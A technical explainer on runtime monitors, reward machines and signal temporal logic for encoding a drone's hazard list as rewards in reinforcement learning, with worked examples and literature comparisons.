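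If the label contains *clear*, the first part is *true*, so the whole formula becomes *true*. If it contains *release* but not *clear*, both parts are *false*, so the formula becomes *false*. If it contains neither, the first part is *false* and the second reduces to H2, so the formula is unchanged. Progression can therefore produce only three formulas, *true*, *false* and H2, and each becomes a state of the monitor.

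| State | *clear* in the label | *release* without *clear* | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (H2) | Satisfied | Violated | Waiting |
| Satisfied (*true*) | Satisfied | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Violated (*false*) | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Flight A goes to "satisfied" at step 1 and stays there, so its release at step 3 doesn't violate H2. Flight B stays in "waiting" through steps 1 and 2 and goes to "violated" at step 3. H2 needs only one bit of memory, which records whether the monitor is in "waiting" or "satisfied".

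The monitor turns H2 from a condition on the whole history into a condition on the present state of the drone and the monitor together, which gives it the same form as H1. Kupferman and Vardi describe this as a reduction to invariance checking, in which a system obeys a safety property if it never enters the monitor's "violated" state. A designer can therefore attach a reward to the monitor's transitions.

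The monitor for H1 has two states, "watching" and "violated". The monitor for the strict H3 needs 12. One state means that no warning is unanswered, ten count the steps since the oldest unanswered warning (from 0 to 9), and the last is "violated". Heading for base answers every warning so far, so the monitor need not track later ones separately. In general, a deadline of $d$ steps takes $d + 2$ states. If the drone acts ten times a second and has a minute to respond, the monitor needs 602 states.

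### When progression reports too late

Progression rewrites symbols and can overlook a contradiction. Suppose two analysts each add an entry about the step after a battery warning. One requires the drone to head for base at that step, and the other forbids it, because they want the drone to hold its position first:

$$G(\mathit{low} \to X\,\mathit{home}) \wedge G(\mathit{low} \to X\,\neg\mathit{home})$$

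No trace with a warning can satisfy both requirements, so the one-step trace {*low*} is already a bad prefix. Simple progression turns the formula into the conjunction of $\mathit{home} \wedge \neg\mathit{home}$ and the original formula, and detects the violation only at the next step, when either $\mathit{home}$ or $\neg\mathit{home}$ is false.

Kupferman and Vardi call a bad prefix informative if its steps refute the formula piece by piece, with no need to notice that two pieces conflict. They sort safety formulas into three levels. In an intentionally safe formula, such as H1, H2 or the strict H3, every bad prefix is informative. In an accidentally safe formula, such as the pair of conflicting entries, some bad prefixes are uninformative, but every violation eventually produces an informative one. In a pathologically safe formula, some violations never produce one. For example, $G(\neg\mathit{near}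 \vee F\,\mathit{false})$ means the same as H1, but after a near approach, simple progression keeps $F\,\mathit{false}$ forever and never reports the violation.

Kupferman and Vardi proved that a formula built only from the safety operators is never pathologically safe. Simple progression will therefore catch every violation of such a formula, though it may do so a few steps late. They did not expect to see accidentally or pathologically safe formulas often in practice, since both involve redundancy. Accidentally safe formulas seem likely in a long hazard list with several authors, where an uninformative prefix is a useful warning that two entries conflict.

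### How large a monitor can get

An automaton that recognises every bad prefix of a safety formula can need a doubly exponential number of states. For a formula of length $n$, Kupferman and Vardi proved an upper bound of $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ states and showed that some formulas need $2^{2^{\Omega(\sqrt{n})}}$.

In their hard case, a system emits a stream of $k$-bit codes, and after a special marker the next code must be one that has not appeared before. A formula of length proportional to $k^2$ can express this rule. But a deterministic monitor is in exactly one state at a time, so it needs a separate state for each possible set of codes used so far. With $k = 5$ there are 32 codes and $2^{32}$ possible sets, so the monitor needs about 4.3 billion states.

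Kupferman and Vardi showed that for formulas that are not pathologically safe, a nondeterministic automaton needs only exponentially many states to catch at least one bad prefix of every violation. A nondeterministic automaton can be in several states at once, so a program runs it by tracking the set of states the automaton could be in and updating that set at each step. For a finished recording, a program can check whether the trace is informative without building the automaton, in time proportional to the length of the trace multiplied by the length of the formula.

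Ordinary requirements rarely come near the worst case. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, generated monitors for 97 LTL formulas from the real specifications behind Dwyer's patterns. For the 54 formulas that a monitor could usefully check, the number of monitor states was about equal to the formula's length. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, note that the translation is doubly exponential in theory but that existing tools, such as Spot, work well in practice.

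The drone's list is small by this measure. A single monitor for H1, H2 and the strict H3 needs 23 states if all violations lead to the same state, but it doesn't record which entry the drone broke. Using three separate monitors, with 2, 3 and 12 states, keeps that information.

### Requirements that never get a verdict

The monitors of Bauer and colleagues give one of three verdicts on the trace so far: true if it is a good prefix, false if it is a bad prefix, and inconclusive otherwise. To build a monitor, they translate both the formula and its negation into automata on infinite traces, then mark the states from which each automaton can still accept some infinite trace. The verdict is false if the formula's automaton can't be in any marked state after the trace so far, and true if the same holds for the negation's automaton. Because this method checks which continuations are still possible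 instead of only rewriting symbols, it reports every violation at the earliest possible step, including the one in the conflicting battery entries.

Their worked example is a program that must not start a thread before it finishes initialising, written $\neg\mathit{spawn}\;U\,\mathit{init}$. Its monitor has the same three states as the one for H2, although the formula uses until and H2 uses weak until. The two operators differ only on traces where neither event ever happens, and on those both monitors remain inconclusive. Confusing the operators therefore matters only when the flight ends.

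For some requirements, no monitor can ever reach a conclusive verdict. A finite trace is an ugly prefix if no finite continuation of it is good or bad, and a formula is monitorable if it has no ugly prefix. The loose H3 is not monitorable, because any finite flight can still end up satisfying it, by heading for base from then on, or violating it, by getting a new warning and ignoring it forever. Its monitor has a single state, which always outputs "inconclusive". Bauer and colleagues got such a monitor for 43 of their 97 formulas, which came from real requirements (they give the number as 44 later in the paper).

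Every safety or co-safety property is monitorable, and so are some properties that are neither. But a monitorable formula can include a hazard that its monitor will never report. For example, $G\,\neg\mathit{near} \wedge G(\mathit{low} \to F\,\mathit{home})$ combines H1 and the loose H3. At any point in a flight, the drone could still come too close to an obstacle and complete a bad prefix, so the formula has no ugly prefix and counts as monitorable. Yet its monitor will never report an ignored battery warning. A safety team that tests its whole list as one formula can therefore miss the entry that no monitor can check. It should check separately whether each entry is a safety property.

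### What the end of an episode changes

Training episodes are finite, and many reinforcement-learning methods use only formulas that a finite automaton can decide. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022), for instance, uses only fragments such as safe, co-safe and finite-trace LTL (LTLf). Under LTLf, every formula is either satisfied or violated when the episode ends. An "always" or "weak until" formula that is still undecided at that point counts as satisfied, while an undecided "eventually" or "until" formula counts as violated.

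The loose H3 becomes checkable in this way. Its automaton has two states, which track whether a warning is unanswered, and a flight that ends with an unanswered warning is a violation. Every episode in Bacchiani's setting has a fixed length, so "eventually" means "before the last step is over". This gives H3 a deadline it didn't have before, set by whoever chose the episode length, perhaps only to save computing time.

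The end of the episode is also an odd deadline, because the time it leaves depends on when the warning comes. In a 200-step episode, a drone warned at step 20 has 180 more steps to turn for base, while one warned at step 195 has five. A policy that always turns 60 steps after the warning satisfies the formula if the last warning comes by step 140 and violates it if the warning comes later. In 50-step episodes, it violates the formula after any warning. If the real battery lasts only 40 steps after the warning and the simulator does not model an empty battery, most of this policy's training flights may count as successes, but in operation the drone will run out of power and fall before it turns back.

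Leaving out the explicit deadline does not save memory either, because how urgently the drone should turn depends on how many steps remain. Bacchiani therefore lets the policy depend on the time step as well as the state. Without a clock in its state, the drone cannot distinguish having 180 steps left from having five.

An episode may also stop only because the simulator reached its time limit, when a real flight would have continued. A warning still open at that point is not evidence of a violation, so the three-valued verdict "inconclusive" describes it better than LTLf's "violated". With the strict H3, this affects only warnings in the last 10 steps, because the monitor has already decided all the earlier ones.

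## How does a reward machine turn monitors into rewards?

A reward machine attaches a number to each of a monitor's transitions, so a learning agent receives a reward instead of only a verdict. The same release command can earn a reward in one machine state and a penalty in another. The agent learns over pairs of an environment state and a machine state, and ordinary reinforcement-learning methods work on these pairs unchanged. The main drawback is that the number of machine states can multiply with every entry on the hazard list.

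### The definition

Toro Icarte and colleagues define a simple reward machine by five parts:

- $U$, a finite set of states.
- $u_0$, the initial state.
- $F$, a set of terminal states, which end the episode. It may be empty.
- $\delta_u$, the transition function, which takes the current state and a label and gives the next state.
- $\delta_r$, the reward function, which takes the current state and a label and gives a number.

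Suppose the machine is in state $u$ and the agent's action $a$ moves the environment from $s$ to $s'$. The labelling function $L$ produces the label $\sigma = L(s, a, s')$. The machine outputs the reward $\delta_r(u, \sigma)$ and moves to state $\delta_u(u, \sigma)$.

In the general form, each machine state outputs a reward function, which computes the reward from $s$, $a$ and $s'$. For H1, the label *near* is the same at 0.24 m from a wall as at 0.01 m, so a simple machine has to give both the same penalty. A general machine can penalize the closer pass more.

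### Two flights through the H2 machine

The monitor for H2 has the states "waiting", "satisfied" and "violated". Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for a delivery that respects H2 and subtracts 10 (an arbitrary value for now) for a release that breaks it.

| State | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Neither *clear* nor *release* | Waiting | 0 |
| Waiting | *clear* only | Satisfied | 0 |
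| Waiting | *clear* and *release* | Satisfied | +1 |
| Waiting | *release* only | Violated | −10 |
| Satisfied | Any label with *release* | Satisfied | +1 |
| Satisfied | Any label without *release* | Satisfied | 0 |
| Violated | Any label | Violated | 0 |

The drone carries one parcel, so it can earn the +1 only once. It looks at the drop zone before descending in flight A but not in flight B.

| Step | Flight A | Reward | Flight B | Reward |
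|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {*clear*}: waiting → satisfied | 0 | {}: waiting → waiting | 0 |
| 2 | {}: satisfied → satisfied | 0 | {}: waiting → waiting | 0 |
| 3 | {*release*}: satisfied → satisfied | +1 | {*release*}: waiting → violated | −10 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the return is 0.98 for flight A, −9.80 for flight B and 0 for carrying the parcel away. At 2 m, the drone therefore maximises its return by releasing the parcel if the machine is in "satisfied" and carrying it away if the machine is in "waiting". A reward that depended only on the environment state could not produce both behaviours.

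### The product process

The product process is a Markov decision process whose states are pairs $\langle s, u \rangle$. Its actions are those of the original environment. Until the machine reaches a terminal state, the transition probabilities are

$$p'(\langle s', u' \rangle \mid \langle s, u \rangle, a) = \begin{cases} p(s' \mid s, a) & \text{if } u' = \delta_u(u, L(s, a, s')) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

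and the reward is $\delta_r(u, L(s, a, s'))$. The environment moves exactly as before, and the machine's next state follows from the label.

Neither expression uses anything from an earlier step, so the reward is Markovian over pairs of environment state and machine state, even though it is not Markovian over environment states alone. This still holds if the machine's transitions and rewards are random. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) states that the reward distribution depends only on the machine's current state and the current label.

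Q-learning, a standard learning method, can therefore run on the pairs. It keeps a table with an estimate $q(s, u, a)$ of the return from taking action $a$ in the pair $\langle s, u \rangle$ and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it moves one entry a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a new estimate:

$$q(s,u,a) \leftarrow q(s,u,a) + \alpha \left[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',u',a') - q(s,u,a) \right]$$

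If the step ends the episode, the term with $\gamma$ drops out. Suppose every entry starts at 0, $\alpha$ is 0.5, and both flights end at the release. Flight A raises the entry for releasing at 2 m in "satisfied" to 0.5, and Flight B lowers the entry for releasing at 2 m in "waiting" to −5. Neither update overwrites the other because the entries are separate.

Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that Q-learning with a table of values still converges to an optimal policy when it uses a reward machine, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every pair. Deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network, have no such guarantee with or without a reward machine. An optimal policy has the highest expected return on the rewards the designer chose, but it may not have the fewest violations.

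### From formulas to a machine

The designer does not have to draw the machine by hand. Camacho and colleagues start from a list of pairs, each with a reward and a formula, and construct the machine in three steps:

1. Convert each formula into a deterministic finite automaton. After every step, this automaton either accepts the trace so far, because it satisfies the formula, or does not.
2. Run all the automata side by side. A state of the reward machine is a tuple with one state from each automaton.
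3. At every step, add up the rewards of those formulas whose automata accept, and output the sum.

The resulting machine provably gives exactly the rewards that the list prescribes. If the automata have $m_1, \dots, m_n$ states, the machine has at most $m_1 \times \dots \times m_n$ states. The construction works for any regular specification, meaning one that a finite automaton can decide. That covers LTLf, past-time LTL, regular expressions, and the safety and co-safety parts of LTL.

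For hazards, the designer has to choose the formula's sign with care. If the list pays +1 for H2 itself, the drone collects the reward at every step before a release, so it gains by putting off a delivery that would end the episode. Attaching a penalty to the negation avoids this. For H2 the negation is

$$\neg\mathit{clear}\;U\,(\mathit{release} \wedge \neg\mathit{clear})$$

A penalty of 10 on this formula creates a different problem. Once the drone has broken H2, every longer trace also satisfies the negation, so the drone loses 10 at every remaining step. In a 200-step episode without discounting, the total penalty is 1,980 for a violation at step 3 but only 10 for the same violation at step 200.

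Camacho and colleagues address a similar problem with rewards instead of penalties in a coffee-delivery task, where an agent standing in the office could collect its reward repeatedly. They add a condition that makes the formula true only at the first delivery. For H2, a designer can likewise use a formula that is true only at the first forbidden release, or put the penalty directly on the transition into "violated", as in the machine above.

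### Combining the drone's three monitors

The single monitor for H1, H2 and the strict H3 has 23 states, made up of the $1 \times 2 \times 11 = 22$ combinations without a violation and one sink state that all violations share. A machine that records each violation separately needs a state for every combination, for a total of $2 \times 3 \times 12 = 72$.

The 23-state machine still lets the designer set a different penalty for each entry at the first violation, because the label and the machine's state just before it are enough to identify the broken entry. For example, *near* means H1, and *release* in "waiting" means H2. After that, the machine stays in the sink and detects no more violations. If the flight continues, a drone that has passed 0.24 m from a wall gets no further penalty for dropping its parcel on an unchecked zone or ignoring the battery. The 72-state machine keeps tracking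 H2 and H3 after a violation of H1, so the designer can penalize each entry once. The smaller machine is enough if the episode ends at the first violation, but rarely enough if it continues.

Longer lists grow quickly under either choice.

| Hazard list | Shared sink | Separate violations |
|---|---|---|
| The drone's three entries | 23 | 72 |
| 10 entries like H2 | 1,025 | 59,049 |
| 20 entries like H2 | 1,048,577 | About 3.5 billion |
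| 5 entries like the strict H3 | 161,052 | 248,832 |

A shared sink greatly reduces the number of states needed for ordering rules but only slightly reduces it for deadlines, because most of their states are used to count steps. These figures all assume that the entries are independent. If ten rules forbid ten different commands until the same *clear* signal, all ten monitors switch together, so three states are enough with a shared sink.

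Running the three monitors separately and adding their outputs takes only 17 stored states. This reduces the machine's storage, but the learner's Q-table still needs entries for every combination of monitor states that occurs. A neural network that receives each monitor's state as a separate input may generalise from one combination to another, but this is not guaranteed.

### What happens after a violation

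Toro Icarte and colleagues have handled failure in two ways for the same task, in which a robot must bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. In their 2018 paper, a broken decoration sends the machine to a state with no further rewards, and the episode continues. In their later paper, it sends the machine to a terminal state, and the episode stops. The return is 0 either way, so the choice affects only how much time the robot spends on a failed run.

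The endings lead to different behaviour once other rewards are present. Suppose the drone loses 0.1 per step to encourage speed, and it is 150 steps from home. Ignoring discounting, it loses 15 on the flight back. If it loses only 10 for a violation that ends the episode, it gets more reward by flying up to the nearest wall. Ending the episode also means that the drone never practises what to do after a violation, but in a real flight it still has to get home after coming within 0.24 m of a wall.

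In *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching slides, Alechina and Logan describe "task completion" machines, which output a non-zero reward only at the end, such as 1 for success and $-\infty$ for a violation. They say that any optimal policy for such a machine satisfies the LTLf formula if it can be satisfied. But if a gust could push the drone into a violation whatever its policy, every policy has an expected return of $-\infty$, and the reward no longer distinguishes a careful policy from a reckless one.

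When the episode continues, the designer also has to decide how often to charge, and the best answer differs between the drone's entries:

- **H1:** A single charge leaves the drone free to hug walls after its first close pass. Charging at every step with *near* gives it a reason to move away. This needs no memory, so the monitor's two states shrink to one and the 72 combinations to 36.
- **H2:** The drone cannot take back a release, so repeated charges change nothing it can still influence. They only make early violations more expensive than late ones. One charge is enough.
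- **H3:** A late turn for base is better than none. The machine can charge at every step after the deadline until the drone turns, then return to the state with no unanswered warning.

The H3 machine still has 12 states, but its "violated" state is no longer permanent. Reward machines are allowed to leave such a state. The machine is therefore no longer a monitor, because a monitor would have to report the missed deadline for the rest of the flight.

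### Showing the machine's state to the agent

The guarantee for the product process holds only if the policy can depend on the machine's state. Suppose the designer computes the rewards with the H2 machine but gives the drone only its position, battery charge and camera image. Flights A and B then update the same table entry for releasing at 2 m. Starting from 0, flight A raises the entry to 0.5 and flight B then lowers it to −4.75. If the two flights are equally common, the entry settles around −4.5, the average of +1 and −10, and the drone learns to carry every parcel away.

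An agent can also try to learn the missing memory with a recurrent neural network, which carries information from step to step. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested this in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, using a grid with an invisible path. A wrong step sent the agent back to the start, so it had to remember where the path went. Five network designs with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of test episodes, and one without memory succeeded in 6%. When the agent also received a bonus for seeing new things, the best design reached 63%, but two older recurrent designs reached only 17% and 18%, and the memoryless one fell to almost zero. Learned memory evidently depends on the network and on how the agent explores. The H2 machine, by contrast, supplies the relevant bit exactly, starting in the first episode.

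Seeing the machine state may still not be enough if the agent does not see the full environment state. Malegaonkar and colleagues call a machine "perfect" if its state, together with the current observation and action, predicts the next observation and reward as well as the whole history would. The H2 machine records whether the camera has shown the zone clear, but not which way the drone was drifting before its view went dark. A drone with only a camera would need additional memory to keep track of the drift.

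If the policy takes the machine's state as input, the drone must run the labelling function and the machine in operation, whereas a hidden machine is needed only during training. If the detector for *clear* relies on information that only the simulator has, the real drone cannot compute the state its policy needs. Detectors also make mistakes, and *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) studies that setting.

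### What finite machines cannot express

A reward machine can distinguish histories only through its finite set of states. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, this prevents it from, for example, counting how often the agent has reached a state. Suppose a drone should earn a reward only if it brings back as many empty crates as it delivered parcels, with no upper limit on either. There are $n + 1$ possible numbers of deliveries from 0 to $n$, so a machine with $n$ states must be in the same state after at least two of them. If the drone then brings back enough crates to match one of those two numbers, it earns the same reward in both cases, although it should be rewarded in only one.

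A reward machine can count up to a fixed limit, as the 10-step deadline in H3 shows. For a drone that makes at most eight deliveries per flight, it needs only nine counts, from zero to eight. Real flights and cargo holds are finite, so a hazard list will rarely need anything that a finite machine cannot express in principle. More often, the obstacle is the size of the machine.

Two extensions add expressive power. *Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters that a transition can raise, lower or test for zero. One counter solves the crate problem, and two are enough to simulate any computer program. But the counter values become part of the product process. The paper keeps them finite by limiting the episode's length, so a counter that rises by at most 1 per step can reach at most 200 in a 200-step episode.

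Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, add a stack, a memory that returns the most recent item first. This suits a rule such as "after losing the satellite signal, retrace the route you came by". A policy that reads the whole stack has to distinguish every possible route, and there are about $10^{30}$ routes of 50 moves in four directions. But the next move back depends only on the move at the top of the stack, so a policy that reads only the top has to distinguish five cases, the four directions and an empty stack. The paper gives a test for when a policy with this limited view can do as well as one that reads the whole stack.

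Other extensions mainly make machines shorter to write. *Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving a machine numbers, such as the distance to a target, as well as true-or-false propositions. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) applies numeric machines to jobs that an agent may do in any order. Ten such jobs have 3,628,800 possible orders, and an ordinary machine for them needs 1,024 states, one for each set of finished jobs. A numeric machine replaces these states with a variable for the jobs remaining. The agent cannot learn from it directly, because one state now covers many stages of the task. A program must first unfold it into an ordinary machine, which is possible only if every variable is discrete and bounded. To make the learning problem smaller too, Levina and colleagues split the machine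 so that each state corresponds to one job. The agent can then learn one policy per job and a rule for choosing the order.

*Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2022) lets one machine call another and resume when the second finishes. A designer could write the pattern "warning, then response" once and reuse it throughout a hazard list. Because a machine may not call itself, directly or indirectly, a program can always flatten the hierarchy into a single machine, though the result can be exponentially larger.

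The timed machines in *About Time* similarly express deadlines with fewer states, using clocks that transitions can test and reset. A clock that starts at the warning reduces H3 to three states, whether the deadline is 10 steps or 600. When clocks count whole steps, the product process still contains every clock value up to the largest one that a transition tests, so the learner faces about as many situations as it would without clocks.

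Stochastic reward machines handle random rewards. An ordinary reward machine outputs a fixed reward for each state and label. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), when a program has to infer such a machine from noisy rewards, either no machine fits the data or the inferred one becomes huge by fitting the noise. A designer who derives the machine from a hazard list avoids this problem by choosing the rewards directly.

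All these machines except the numeric ones take only true-or-false labels, and somebody has to write a detector to produce them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) remove the need for detectors by putting formulas over the raw observations on the transitions, and they report the same results as existing reward-machine methods. For H1, the condition on the transition would be "distance below 0.25 m". The *clear* signal in H2 would be much harder to write this way, because it depends on what a camera image shows.

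## How does signal temporal logic grade near misses?

A drone that passes a wall at 0.26 m and one that stays 5 m away both satisfy H1, and *near* is false throughout both flights. Signal temporal logic (STL) uses the measured distances instead of true-or-false labels, so it can score the two flights differently. The score, called robustness, is positive if the flight satisfies the formula and negative if it violates it, and its size is the margin by which it does so. Using robustness directly as a reward has two problems. Robustness depends on the history of the flight, and maximising its average can favour a policy that breaks the rules more often.

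### Formulas and scores

STL replaces each proposition with a numerical predicate of the form $\mu(s) \geq 0$, where $\mu$ is a function of the current state. For H1, $\mu$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus 0.25 m. "Not", "and" and "or" work as before, and the temporal operators can carry time bounds. $F_{[a,b]}\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at some time between $a$ and $b$ time units from now, and $G_{[a,b]}\varphi$ means that it holds throughout that interval. The strict version of H3, which needed a chain of nested nexts in LTL, becomes $G(\mathit{low} \to F_{[0,10]}\,\mathit{home})$.

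The robustness $\rho(\varphi, t)$ of a formula at time $t$ follows from these rules:

$$\rho(\mu \geq 0,\, t) = \mu(s_t) \qquad \rho(\neg\varphi,\, t) = -\rho(\varphi, t)$$

$$\rho(\varphi \wedge \psi,\, t) = \min(\rho(\varphi,t),\, \rho(\psi,t)) \qquad \rho(\varphi \vee \psi,\, t) = \max(\rho(\varphi,t),\, \rho(\psi,t))$$

$$\rho(G_{[a,b]}\varphi,\, t) = \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t') \qquad \rho(F_{[a,b]}\varphi,\, t) = \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t')$$

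$$\rho(\varphi\,U_{[a,b]}\,\psi,\, t) = \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \min\Big(\rho(\psi,t'),\, \min_{t'' \in [t,\,t')} \rho(\varphi,t'')\Big)$$

"And" and "always" take the minimum because everything they cover has to hold. "Or" and "eventually" take the maximum because one success is enough.

### Scoring a short flight

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose H3 allows 2 steps instead of 10. The battery warning sounds below 20% charge, and "heading for base" means flying towards it at 1 m/s or more.

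| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest obstacle (m) | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Battery charge (%) | 24 | 22 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 |
| Speed towards base (m/s) | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |

The robustness of H1 is the smallest distance minus 0.25, which is 0.05. The drone satisfied H1 with 5 cm to spare.

For H3, the part inside "always" means "not *low*, or eventually *home*". Its score at each step is therefore the larger of two numbers: the charge minus 20, and the highest value of speed minus 1 over that step and the next two. The table covers only steps 1 to 4 because the deadlines for later steps fall after the flight ends.

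| Step | Charge − 20 | Best speed − 1 before the deadline | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

"Always" takes the minimum of the last column, so the robustness of H3 is 0.5. If the drone turns one step later, with speeds of −1, 0.5 and 1.5 at steps 4 to 6, the score at step 3 falls to −0.5 and the flight violates H3.

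That −0.5 measures the shortfall in speed at the deadline, not the delay. A drone that crept towards base at 0.5 m/s from step 4 onwards would also score −0.5, although it never properly turned for home. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead trains agents on temporal robustness, which is based on shifts in time. Neither kind of margin helps with H2 while *release* and *clear* can only be true or false.

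### Why the present state is not enough

At step 6 the drone is 1.5 m from the nearest obstacle, but its robustness for H1 is still 0.05 because of step 4. A drone that had stayed 1.5 m away throughout could be in the same state with a robustness of 1.25, so robustness is not a Markov reward.

Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, compute robustness once, at the end of each run. Their learning method compares whole runs, so it does not need a reward at every step, as Q-learning and similar methods do. The margin at each step could serve as that reward, but the sum of the margins is not the robustness of the formula. A drone that spends 100 steps at 5 m from any obstacle and then hits a wall would still have a high total.

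H1 needs only one extra number in the state, the smallest margin so far. H3 needs the timing of earlier warnings, and more deeply nested formulas need more information in the state.

### Storing the recent past

*Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Aksaray, Jones and colleagues, 2016) replaces each state with the sequence of the last $\tau$ states. The method covers formulas with an outer "always" or "eventually" around an inner formula, and the time span of the inner formula determines $\tau$. For the strict H3, the inner formula spans 10 steps beyond the current one, so each sequence needs 11 states. On a grid of 100 cells with nine possible moves per step, there can be up to about 350 billion such sequences. Wang and colleagues note that temporal robustness needs an even longer history to cover the time shifts.

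The history makes the inner score available at each step, but the outer operator still takes a maximum or minimum over the whole run, while Q-learning maximises a sum. According to Li and colleagues, the 2016 method bridges this gap with the approximation

$$\max(x_1, \dots, x_n) \approx \frac{1}{\beta} \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{\beta x_i}$$

Each term inside the logarithm can serve as the reward for its step. The approximation can be too high by up to $\log(n)/\beta$, which is 0.53 for 200 steps and $\beta = 10$. That is more than twice the separation limit in H1 if the scores are in metres. A larger $\beta$ reduces the error but makes the rewards extreme. With $\beta = 100$, a margin of 1 gives a reward of about $10^{43}$.

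*Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata* (Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on small grids. It came second of four on a task with a single deadline in a 6 × 6 grid, though its results were unstable. On a patrolling task in a 4 × 4 grid, it performed poorly when the time horizon was extended by a few steps. A task in a 25 × 25 grid had too many states for the method to run.

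### Simpler formulas, funnels and tubes

Another approach is to use only formulas with little nesting. Some methods handle these by adding a few bookkeeping variables to the state. For H3, one variable could count the steps since the oldest unanswered warning, as the monitor does.

*Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (Saxena, Gorantla and Jagtap, 2022) uses a funnel, a bound on robustness that tightens exponentially over time. Suppose the drone must be within 1 m of the drop zone after 10 seconds. The funnel might allow a distance of 20 m at the start, 4.5 m after 5 seconds and 1 m after 10. The agent needs only its current state and a clock to tell whether it is inside the funnel. The method works for a fragment of STL.

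Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, extend the idea to all of STL. A separate program first computes a tube, a region that moves and changes size over time, such that any path that stays inside it satisfies the formula. For a round tube with centre $c(t)$ and radius $r(t)$, the reward is

$$k\,(r(t) - \lVert x_t - c(t) \rVert)$$

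where $k$ is a scaling factor. It is largest at the centre, zero at the edge and negative outside. The agent again needs only its state and a clock. In three simulated tasks, computing the tube took between 0.91 seconds and about a minute, and training took between 15 minutes and an hour. The tube controller that they used as a baseline for a spacecraft exceeded the limits of its actuators, while the learned policy respected them.

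For a box-shaped tube, the reward adds up the margins in each dimension:

$$\sum_i k_i \min(x_t^i - \mathit{lower}_i(t),\; \mathit{upper}_i(t) - x_t^i)$$

This sum can be positive outside the tube, although Jagabathula and colleagues describe both rewards as positive inside it and as a penalty outside. With $k_i = 1$, a drone that is 0.2 m outside the box horizontally and 0.5 m inside it vertically gets +0.3. In their cart-pole task, where a moving cart swings up a pole, the tube was box-shaped and the trained cart briefly left it. Leaving a tube doesn't necessarily violate the formula, because paths outside it may also satisfy the formula. But the researchers acknowledge that leaving the tube could mean a collision, and they leave hard guarantees to future work.

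Tubes also suit scheduled tasks better than hazards with unpredictable triggers. A tube depends only on the clock, so it can't change in response to a battery warning. To guarantee H3, it would have to direct the drone towards base around every moment when a warning might come, or keep the charge above 20% throughout.

### A reward machine with clocks

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) builds memory by translating the formula into a timed automaton that can split into copies, each with its own clock. For H3, the automaton splits at a battery warning. One copy continues to monitor for further warnings, while the other sets its clock to zero and accepts if the drone heads for base in time or rejects once the deadline has passed. A flight satisfies H3 only if every copy accepts. The list of copies and their clocks becomes part of the agent's state,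 which makes the reward Markovian.

To reward margins as well, the machine treats each measurement as if it contained random error, so a predicate holds with some probability. Each copy carries a share of the total probability, and a split divides that share equally. The reward at each step is a constant $r$ times the total probability in accepting states.

The paper's worked example has the same trigger-and-response structure as H3. An object must reach the region between positions 3 and 5, then return within 1 time unit whenever it leaves. With $r = 0.1$, the highest possible reward per step is 0.1.

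1. The machine starts with all its probability in the accepting "watching" state.
2. The object is at 3.1, only just inside the region. The assumed error gives a 0.4 probability that it is really outside. Half of this goes to a new copy with a clock, and the reward is 0.08.
3. After 0.9 time units the object is at 5.0, exactly on the edge, so the probability of being outside is 0.5. Another copy starts, and the reward is 0.07.
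4. After a further 0.3 time units the object is at 3.8, well inside. The second copy still has time and accepts. The first copy's clock has reached 1.2, so the 0.1 of probability still waiting there is rejected permanently. The reward is 0.09.

The object never left the region according to its measured positions, but two near misses permanently reduced its reward.

Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of 1, the maximum, satisfies the formula with probability 1. A return of 1 requires the full reward at every step, which is impossible in a task that begins with a journey to a goal, because the machine isn't in an accepting state until the agent arrives. The theory limits the loss by discounting less during the journey. With $r = 0.01$, a journey of 100 steps multiplies the later return by 0.99. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.99 throughout, which multiplies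 it by 0.37.

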